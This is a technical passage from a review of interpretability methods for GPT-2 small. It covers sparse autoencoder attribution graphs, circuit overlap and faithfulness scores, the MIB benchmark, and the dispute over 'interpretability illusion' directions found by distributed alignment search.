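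David suspects that ordinary SAEs fail because each one approximates a single place in the model, and that cross-layer transcoders would do better. The greater-than graph only partly supports this idea, because its features were often readable but didn't form a clean comparison. For IOI, a cross-layer transcoder with frozen attention still wouldn't explain how the model chooses the name.

### Whether the edges predict interventions

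If an edge in a feature graph shows an earlier feature contributing 2 to a later one, removing the earlier feature should lower the later one by about 2. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested such predictions on pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. These edges are derivatives taken before the intervention, and the predictions rely on the same features staying active afterwards.

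That assumption often fails for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If removing an earlier feature lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's coefficient drops from 3 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9, but the graph predicts only that the second's will drop by 0.2.

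In 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair, removing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected. In the main pair, from Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. Li then used the same derivatives to update all the scores and select the top features again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

The problem is much smaller for SAEs with a ReLU, whose coefficients reach zero gradually. On a ReLU pair, the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. This suggests the problem is also small for the IOI graphs and Goodfire's greater-than graph, which use ReLU dictionaries. But the experiments changed one position at a time and measured the effect at the same position, so they didn't test how information moves between positions, which both circuits depend on.

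Accurate feature predictions also didn't guarantee accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted coefficients into the main pair's model on a subject-verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the true one. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285, against 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features enter or leave the selection, the SAE's reconstruction changes by more than the model's activation does. The error term changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess, but the test held the error term fixed.

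Such errors are a particular concern in circuits with several steps. When Li passed a predicted change through the features of a middle layer and on to a third layer, the ordinary graph's error was 0.884. The error was 0.053 when the change was followed through the residual stream without being converted into features halfway. The IOI graphs should lose less at each step, because they decompose what each component adds to the residual stream instead of the whole stream. However, the route from the repeated "John" to the answer "Mary" passes through several attention layers, and the graph discards an error term at each one.

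## Scoring against published circuits: head lists and the MIB benchmark

Ge and colleagues compared their feature graphs with the known IOI circuit by reading the graphs. A quicker method is to compute an overlap score by counting how many of the attention heads predicted to belong to a circuit are on the published list. O'Neill and Bui used overlap scores to test SAEs for finding circuits in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, and reported better agreement than earlier search algorithms.

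Such a score depends on the published list being right, which two other papers from 2024 give reasons to doubt. The benchmark *MIB* instead scores circuits mostly by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Ranking heads by integer codes

For each of three tasks, O'Neill and Bui collected 250 positive examples, which the model can't complete without the circuit, and 250 negative examples, which look similar but have no correct answer.

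| Task | Positive example | Change in the negative example |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to" | "Andrej" replaces the second "Elon" |
| Greater-than | "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" | "19" replaces the final "20" |
| Docstring | Documentation that lists a Python function's arguments in order | Random names replace the arguments |

The docstring circuit comes from a small four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. The other two tasks use GPT-2 small.

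O'Neill and Bui average each head's output over all token positions, which gives 144 vectors of 768 numbers per example in GPT-2 small. They train one SAE for all the heads on ten examples, half of them positive. It has 200 features, so it compresses the vectors, whereas most SAEs have many more features than their input has dimensions. For each head and example, they then keep only the index of the most active feature as an integer code, discarding that feature's coefficient and all the other active features.

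A head's score is the number of codes that occur in its positive examples but never in its negative ones. Suppose a head has the codes 12, 12, 31, 7 and 12 on five positive examples, and 7, 7, 40, 7 and 12 on five negative ones. Only code 31 is unique to the positive examples, so the head scores 1. Heads with scores above a threshold form the predicted circuit.

A second version uses pairs of heads. For each pair, it counts the combinations of codes that occur only in positive examples. It then keeps the half of the pairs with the highest counts and scores each head by how often it appears among them. O'Neill and Bui call this edge-level identification, but its output is still a list of heads.

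Neither version requires patching, or a metric such as the logit difference. The whole process takes less than 15 seconds for GPT-2 small.

### Precision, recall and ROC AUC

Suppose a model has eight heads, and a published circuit contains three of them:

| Head | Codes unique to positive examples | In the published circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Yes |
| B | 7 | No |
| C | 6 | Yes |
| D | 4 | No |
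| E | 3 | Yes |
| F | 2 | No |
| G | 1 | No |
| H | 0 | No |

If the threshold is 6, the method predicts A, B and C. Two of them are among the circuit's three heads, so precision and recall are both 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 3 adds D and E. Recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 3/5.

The ROC AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen head from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen head from outside it. There are 15 such pairs here. Head A ranks above all five heads outside the circuit, C above four and E above three, so the AUC is 12/15, or 0.8. A random ranking would average 0.5.

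When a circuit contains few of a model's heads, the AUC can be high even if most of the predicted heads are wrong. At the threshold with the best F1 score, O'Neill and Bui's method predicts 29 heads for greater-than, while their reference circuit has nine. Even if the 29 include all nine, precision is only 31% and the F1 score is 0.47. But the false positive rate, which the ROC curve uses instead of precision, would be just 15%, because the 20 extra heads are a small share of the 135 heads outside the circuit. For IOI, the method predicts 40 heads and the published circuit has 26, so precision is at most 65%.

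### How the method compared with others

O'Neill and Bui compared their method with three others. ACDC, a search algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without harming the output. Head importance scoring estimates each head's effect from gradients.

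The SAE method had a higher AUC than all three on IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, except that ACDC did better on docstring completion in the comparison based on pairs of heads. The SAE method also found the two negative name movers and head 2.2, one of the two previous-token heads. ACDC found these kinds of heads only at thresholds so low that it also returned many extraneous ones.

A control experiment suggests that much of the information about which heads matter is available without an SAE, given enough examples. O'Neill and Bui subtracted each head's average output on negative examples from its average on positive ones, and ranked the heads by the length of the difference. With ten examples, this did worse than the SAE method. With about 500, it reached an AUC of roughly 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than, although more examples made it worse on docstring completion.

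The choice of negative examples also matters. On greater-than, O'Neill and Bui tried five kinds and got the best score with the impossible end dates. Start years ending in 01 worked less well, and unrelated sentences did considerably worse. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used the 01 years to find the published circuit. On IOI, adding random web text to the negative examples lowered the score. O'Neill and Bui recommend examples that resemble the task but switch the circuit off. The advice is sensible, but they checked it against a published circuit, which someone exploring a new task wouldn't have.

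### Finding heads without finding variables

A good overlap score shows agreement on the circuit's location but not on its variables, because the method checks only whether a code appears in the negative examples, not what the code means. If head 9.9 had ten uninterpretable codes that occurred only in positive examples, it would rank as high as if each code stood for a name.

In a separate greater-than experiment, O'Neill and Bui trained an SAE with 100 features on prompts with different centuries and start years, then plotted the feature activations in two dimensions. The centuries separated almost perfectly. The two-digit years were in rough order in one part of the plot but had no visible order in another, even though the comparison depends on them. O'Neill and Bui say they can't explain why the SAE emphasises the century.

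This could also affect which heads the method selects. The negative examples for greater-than change the century at the end of the prompt, so a head that only copies the century could produce different codes on positive and negative examples. It would then get a high score without carrying information about the start year.

Averaging over token positions removes more of the circuit's structure. A list of heads can match the IOI circuit completely without showing which heads act at the second "John" and which at the end of the sentence, or how the heads affect one another.

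The greater-than reference leaves out even more, because it contains only nine attention heads and none of the MLPs that make the comparison. A method could recover all nine heads and still show nothing about how GPT-2 small determines which years are later. When O'Neill and Bui tested their predicted circuit on the model, they replaced the outputs of the other heads but left the MLPs in place, so their test didn't check whether the circuit explained the comparison either.

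### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated this test in different ways and found that the result depends heavily on the method.

They identify six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model to test a circuit:

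- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them;
- what value to put in place of the original activation;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

The seven earlier studies they examined, including those on IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, all used different combinations.

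For IOI, ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Connections at specific token positions most closely match the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, but ablating such connections outside it gave a median score well above 100%. Scores were generally lower when the ablation used activations from individual prompts with three different names instead of the average over those prompts, or when it covered every token position. The score was higher when the indirect object came second in the sentence, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average.

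The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average logit difference. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit.

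The example also shows that a circuit can match the model on average while giving too large a logit difference on some prompts and too small a one on others. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

O'Neill and Bui also show how much the score depends on the test. They replaced the activations of heads outside the published IOI circuit with activations from prompts in which the subject's name had been swapped. The circuit's logit difference was then 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the full model, so the same 26 heads recovered about 116% of the model's logit difference instead of 87%.

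### When the ablation defines the circuit

These differences matter more because different methods may lead to different circuits. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights a program called Tracr compiles from explicit code, so the algorithm in each model is known exactly.

One of these models calculates the proportion of earlier characters that are an "x". An attention head in its second layer uses information about token positions that comes directly from the input. This information is the same for every prompt, so replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems irrelevant. But setting it to zero removes the information, which makes the connection seem essential. Either answer is reasonable, depending on whether we count working out the positions as part of the task.

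Conmy and colleagues searched this model by patching in activations from other prompts, but compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation. All three search algorithms appeared to miss part of that circuit because the search and the reference used different ablation methods. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference to match the search, and adapted two of the algorithms to score connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

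The same problem could affect O'Neill and Bui's comparison, which builds on the code and results of Conmy and colleagues. If the other algorithms searched with one kind of ablation and the published lists came from another, some of the algorithms' apparent errors may not be real. Measuring the size of this effect would require repeating the comparison with matching ablations.

Any choice of ablation also affects which heads are found in the IOI circuit. Mean ablation over prompts with other names misses the heads that make the model produce a name at all, whereas zero ablation includes them. Miller and colleagues therefore warn that a circuit's overlap with a published one can be misleading if the two were found using different ablations.

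### High overlap with a circuit that doesn't work

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a separate problem with overlap scores. Circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP) contain most of the components in the hand-mapped circuits, but they don't always reproduce the model's behaviour. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each of the 32,491 connections in their graph of GPT-2 small.

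On IOI, circuits built from exact patching scores soon recovered more than 80% of the model's performance as they grew, while EAP circuits levelled off at about 60%. On a task that requires a verb to agree with its subject, EAP circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 connections, partly because many of their heads had no inputs. They also lacked the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the other methods included and which much of the computation depends on. A list of heads wouldn't show that this connection was missing.

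EAP uses the gradient at one point, which can be close to zero even if a larger change would affect the output. To avoid this problem, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov developed EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the original and corrupted prompts. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on several tasks, though not on IOI.

They also compared circuits for different tasks. Across all pairs, circuits that shared more components tended to work better on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.86, but moderate overlap was a poor predictor. The circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a thing's category had an overlap of 0.58, measured as the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two circuits. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on capitals, while the capital circuit recovered only 20% on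 categories. The overlap score is the same in both directions, so it can't reflect this difference.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* doesn't recommend faithfulness as the only test, because a faithful circuit can omit components that reduce performance. Measuring its overlap with a complete circuit would detect such omissions, but the paper cautions that circuits found by hand may be too unreliable for this.

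### Deciding which list is wrong

If dictionary features implicate a head outside the published circuit, the most direct test is to ablate it. An effect on the task would suggest that the published list is incomplete. If there is no effect, the head's features may only reflect a difference between the positive and negative examples. A backup head can also appear irrelevant when ablated alone, so the test should include ablating the heads it might replace.

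For greater-than, O'Neill and Bui's method predicted several heads in layers 10 and 11 that aren't in the published circuit. They suggest that the heads may appear to do work that the MLPs actually do, because their SAE takes only attention outputs as input. The heads could also be reading the results of earlier MLPs without contributing to the answer. Patching the heads individually would help distinguish these two possibilities.

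O'Neill and Bui tested the predicted circuits as a whole:

| Heads left intact | IOI: heads | IOI: logit difference | Greater-than: heads | Greater-than: probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 3.55 | 144 | 77.0% |
| Published circuit | 26 | 4.11 | 9 | 71.3% |
| SAE method's circuit | 40 | 3.62 | 29 | 76.5% |
| Random heads | 40 | −2.23 | 29 | −37.9% |

On both tasks, the SAE method's circuits match the full model more closely than the published ones do. This suggests that some of the extra heads matter, but the comparison favours larger circuits, since a circuit with all 144 heads would match the model perfectly. A fairer control would add randomly chosen heads to the published circuits until they were as large as the SAE method's.

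Missing heads can be equally ambiguous. In the docstring model, the SAE method left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which are in the published circuit, but Conmy and colleagues had already concluded from ACDC and manual interpretation that neither head is relevant on the docstring prompts. The mismatch is therefore more likely an error in the published circuit than in the SAE method.

For IOI, the method found only one of the two previous-token heads. These heads do the same thing whether or not the name is repeated later, so, as O'Neill and Bui note, they should behave the same way on positive and negative examples. A method that looks for differences between those examples could miss these heads even with a perfect dictionary, so the omission is weak evidence against the SAE. Missing a name mover would be much stronger evidence, because its output should change when the sentence no longer has a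 clear indirect object.

### Scoring circuits by faithfulness

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues avoid most of these problems by fixing the prompts, the counterfactual prompts and the metric in advance. The benchmark has two tracks, one for circuits and one for variables. Both use IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, and the variable track also has a task about the attributes of cities. Neither track includes greater-than. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do.

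In the circuit track, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. Two scores summarise the results over $k$, the proportion of connections in the circuit:

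$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A high circuit performance ratio (CPR) means that circuits do the task well, while a low circuit-model distance (CMD) means that they behave like the full model. If faithfulness is 0.5 for half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, the CPR is 1, the same as if the circuits always matched the model, but the CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

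Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they specified, following an earlier project called InterpBench. Because they know which connections belong to this circuit, an overlap score is meaningful here. The table shows some of the IOI results, including those for the hybrid ensemble, a later method that averages scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. The method comes from a competition described by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

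| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CPR on GPT-2 small (higher is better) | AUC on the model with a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | – |

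Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random at finding the known circuit in a different model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, because it is slow, or that testing connections one at a time may miss how they work together. The scores don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a method with an excellent faithfulness score on one model can fail to find the right connections in another.

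The hybrid ensemble's scores also show that no single circuit is best for IOI. Its CPR of 2.43 means that its circuits had an average faithfulness of 2.43, compared with 1 for the full model. Circuits with that average must have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the method's CMD was 0.03, so different circuits must have produced the two scores. The circuits used for CPR favour the indirect object as strongly as possible, perhaps by omitting the negative name movers, while those used for CMD reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour.

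The MIB track is a better test of a circuit than overlap with a published list. However, none of the circuit methods in these comparisons uses an SAE or a transcoder, so the results don't show how well dictionary features would do.

### Testing features against causal variables

The benchmark tests dictionaries in its second track, which measures whether a method can find a chosen variable inside the language model. Researchers first write a simple causal model of the task. For multiple-choice questions, its variables are the position of the correct answer and the letter at that position, which is determined by the first variable. A method must find features that correspond to one of these variables. The test then copies the values of those features from a run on another prompt and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

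Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing features:

- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the causal model's predictions to learn new directions for each variable.
- Masking uses the same predictions to select from existing units. These can be the plain dimensions of the activation, the features of an SAE or the directions from PCA.
- The simplest baseline copies the whole activation.

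The SAEs were published ones for Gemma and Llama. For Llama-3.1 8B, the percentages of correct outputs, averaged over layers, were:

| Variable | DAS | Plain dimensions | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: position of answer | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Science questions: answer letter | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Questions about colours: position of answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
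| Questions about colours: answer letter | 94 | 86 | 80 | 77 |
| Addition: whether to carry a one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| City: continent | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| City: country | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| City: language | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

SAE features did worse than plain dimensions on every variable. The same was true for Gemma-2 2B, though the gap was only one or two points on some variables. This is a poor result for SAEs, because the method used labels to choose their features, and nobody had to interpret them. DAS beat plain dimensions on almost every variable, so other directions can be better units, but these SAEs didn't supply them.

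The score depends only on whether the intervention works, not on how many units it changes, so it leaves out one possible advantage of SAEs. If ten SAE features worked almost as well as several hundred plain dimensions, they would be easier for a person to study but would still score lower. The carry variable is also a doubtful test, because the poor results for every method may mean that the models don't use it.

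### The IOI variables in MIB

For IOI, the benchmark uses the two signals that Wang and colleagues found in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, one for the subject's position and one for its name. Mueller and colleagues repeated the original experiment on their own prompts and fitted a new linear formula for the logit difference. They then tested how closely the model's logit difference followed the formula when they changed one signal at a time. The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better:

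| Method | Position signal | Name signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Masking, plain dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Masking, PCA directions | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The best division into whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the name to head 8.10. Choosing features within the heads gave better results, which suggests that position and name aren't cleanly separated by head. The methods that choose features barely differ on position, however. Even the best results are typically off by about 1.4 or 1.5 logits, so a linear formula using the two signals leaves much of the variation between prompts unexplained.

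This comparison has no SAE results for IOI, so the poor results in the previous table all come from other tasks and larger models. For GPT-2 small, the editing tests by Makelov and colleagues and *SAGE* remain the closest evidence on how well SAE features capture these variables.

The 2025 competition didn't fill this gap. Arad and colleagues received entries from only one team in the variable track, and none covered IOI. Both of the team's methods add nonlinear steps to DAS. One raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70% on Llama-3.1 8B, but Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods may find variables the model doesn't use.

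The IOI part of this track also takes its locations from the published circuit. Its baselines cover only the four heads that Wang and colleagues identified, so they can't show whether other heads carry the same signals. Mueller and colleagues have invited entries that find the corresponding heads in the three larger models, which have no published list. For GPT-2 small, researchers could train SAEs on the outputs of the four known heads and select features with the same masking procedure. This would directly compare SAE features with plain dimensions and DAS on the variables of the IOI circuit.

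## Features and directions that pass a test without driving the behaviour

A feature can track a behaviour closely and still have no effect on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) reports one such feature, found in a comparison of the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets right with those it gets wrong. Conversely, patching a direction can change the model's answer even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

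### A feature for "the keys"

The researchers generated 300 IOI prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects that one person gives to the other. They counted a prompt as a success only if the model's next word was the indirect object's name, which happened on 79.7% of prompts. They passed the residual stream at the input to layer 8 through a published SAE with 24,576 features and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens.

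They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between a feature's average activation on failures and on successes, divided by the pooled standard deviation. After a strict correction for multiple tests, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. Feature 17,491 had the largest difference, with a $d$ of 2.93. Its average activation was about 56 times higher on failures (10.28 against 0.18), and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys.

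One of the eight objects was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with this object (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same counts as for prompts with "the keys". In a prompt that ends with "gave the keys to", the word "keys" is among the last three tokens.

The researchers' first interpretation was that the word activates a cryptographic concept, which then disrupts the IOI computation. They tested this with three controls.

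### What the three controls can show

The first control removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell from three correct answers to two (6.7% to 4.4%). This rules out the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer causes the failures. A group of features could still be responsible. The next nine in the ranking had values of $d$ between 2.66 and 2.90, so several of them may carry the same information. The damage could also have happened in an earlier layer. Replacing the whole residual stream at the word "keys" with its value at "book" would show whether later layers still depend on what is stored there.

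The second control compared how well different representations predict failure. A logistic regression on the raw 768-dimensional residual stream had an AUC of 0.929, against 0.927 for the top 100 SAE features, so the SAE made the signal easier to name without improving detection. This result is little evidence about what causes the failures, because the SAE computes its features from the residual stream, and even a feature that caused them would be detectable there.

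Feature 17,491 alone had an AUC of 0.839. A yes-or-no label for whether the object is "the keys" would do equally well, if we count ties as half:

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{42}{61}-\tfrac{3}{239}\right)\approx 0.838$$

For the third control, the researchers repeated the analysis on prompts generated from five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first only on the original prompts. The features that replaced it were all in the original top ten, so the instability is in the order of several nearly equal features. All five runs used the same SAE, so the results don't establish whether a retrained SAE would contain the same features. Of the five sets, the original prompts had the highest failure rate for "the keys" and the lowest overall accuracy.

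When the researchers left out the prompts with "the keys", only five features still differed significantly between failures and successes. This also reduced the number of failures, however, which makes differences harder to detect.

The scoring allows an explanation that doesn't involve the IOI circuit. "The keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If GPT-2 small predicted "the", the study would count that as a failure even if the model ranked the right name well above the wrong one. Measuring the logit difference on the 45 prompts would test this.

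This small study of one model, one SAE and one layer looked for correlates of failure and didn't try to recover the circuit, so it can't show that SAE features disagree with the hand-mapped account. The SAE was applied to the input to layer 8, which comes before two of the four S-inhibition heads and all the name movers.

### How a patch can act through a dormant pathway

The feature for "the keys" failed when the researchers intervened on it, so it might seem that an intervention would settle the question. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can mislead too. They studied patches that copy only one direction of an activation from another prompt. If $a_A$ is the activation on the source prompt, $a_B$ the activation on the prompt we are changing, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

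$$a_B + \big(v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B\big)\,v$$

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 3 when IO comes first and −1 when IO comes second, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second coordinate could change the model's answer, but it is 0 on every prompt. The component therefore has no influence on the answer, although its activation reveals the order of the names.

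Now we patch from a prompt with IO first, (3, 0), into one with IO second, (−1, 0), along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$:

1. The dot products with $v$ are $3/\sqrt2$ for the source and $-1/\sqrt2$ for the prompt we are changing.
2. The difference is $4/\sqrt2$.
3. Multiplying this by $v$ gives (2, 2).
4. Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (1, 2).

The second coordinate is now 2, a value it never has on a real prompt, and the model's answer can change. No other patch in the table has this effect:

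| What we copy | Patched activation | Coordinate that affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (3, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (3, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (1, 2) | 2 |

The diagonal combines a direction that varies with the order of the names but has no effect (a disconnected direction) with one that has an effect but doesn't vary (a dormant direction). If $v$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, the patch changes the second coordinate by $4\cos\theta\sin\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will therefore find the diagonal.

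### A misleading direction in MLP 8

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in MLP 8 of GPT-2 small. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so the residual stream carries the signal for name order past it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP in IOI. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations can't affect anything later.

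One experiment used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did best in most of the *MIB* comparisons, to learn one direction in MLP 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at END. Each direction was trained to make the model answer as if the names were in the source prompt's order, then tested on new names, objects and places, and on a new template.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average. The figures in brackets are the share of prompts on which the patch made the model switch to the S name.

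| What they patched | MLP 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its connected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

For the residual stream, the "connected" part is the part that the queries of the three name movers can read. This is an approximation because other heads also read the residual stream, which may explain why the disconnected part still has some effect.

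The results for MLP 8 match the two-dimensional example. Patching the learned direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

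The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. DAS can therefore find a direction the circuit uses, but its score alone doesn't show whether it has.

### The reply and the dispute over "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the direction in MLP 8 an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the researchers who developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions reflect how networks really represent information across many neurons.

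Wu and colleagues' main technical objection uses a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The third hidden value carries the input, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along the connected part alone gives only 1.8, so the test would classify even this obviously correct direction as an illusion.

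The calculation depends on the connected part being shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it before patching, which makes the output here 5, so the correct direction passes. This removes Wu and colleagues' objection in this example, although they state in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen the objection. But the misleading direction in the toy network also passes after rescaling. The network has a single output, so the connected part of every direction points the same way, and the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. MLP 8 has 768 outputs, so the result doesn't apply directly to GPT-2 small.

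Wu and colleagues make a more general argument that holds despite this problem. Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later computation, so a direction that does represent a variable may still have a disconnected part. A large disconnected part is reason to suspect that the direction is misleading, but doesn't prove it.

They also object to the metric, because changing one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit difference without changing the answer. They therefore interpret the result in MLP 8, where only 4.2% of answers switched, as a failure to find anything. But the average logit difference in this experiment is about 3.3, so the 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.5 logits, far more than in their example. Makelov and colleagues also argued in the original paper that several components carry the signal in IOI, so one can matter without changing the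 answer by itself.

The two groups' IOI results are very similar. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through MLP 8, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. In layer 8, leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10 did the most damage, which agrees with the hand-mapped circuit. Neither head changed any answers alone, and the two together changed fewer than 20%, so Wu and colleagues suggest that the signal is spread across many heads. This is weak evidence against the hand-mapped list, because a head can contribute a substantial part of the signal without changing any answers on its own.

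A second experiment on factual recall is less convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that training may only make such a direction produce one particular answer, and that testing it on the same pair can't detect this. The objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used separate test prompts.

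Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. This version keeps the term "illusion", and its authors include Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply.

The description of MLP 8 is still disputed. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, changes the second coordinate by −2 instead of 2, so we could say that the component contains two signals that always cancel and that the patch separates them. This description and the dormant-pathway account predict the same behaviour on ordinary prompts. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less likely, because it would have to be almost exact and because directions like this also appear in an MLP with random weights. These are good reasons to prefer the dormant-pathway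 account, but Makelov and colleagues accept that the true explanation of a network's behaviour is hard to define.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation, although both groups regard it as a good direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together shift the answer the opposite way.

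If we apply this roughly to the IOI results, the rest of MLP 8 contributes about −55 percentage points and the rest of the residual stream about −17. The larger effect doesn't show that the learned direction isolates name order more cleanly than the whole activation does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS is often trained with an objective that rewards ever larger effects, so it selects directions without the components that oppose them. When they instead trained DAS in fourteen models to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared at the last state before the output. Makelov and colleagues also trained their IOI directions to make the logit difference as large or as small as possible, so the same concern applies to those directions.

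### Controls for a claim about a feature

Mean features, the supervised vectors that Makelov and colleagues later built for IO, S and Pos, are less prone to this problem than DAS. A dormant direction has the same value on every prompt, so subtracting the overall average removes it. In the two-dimensional example, the mean features for name order are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and swapping them doesn't change the answer.

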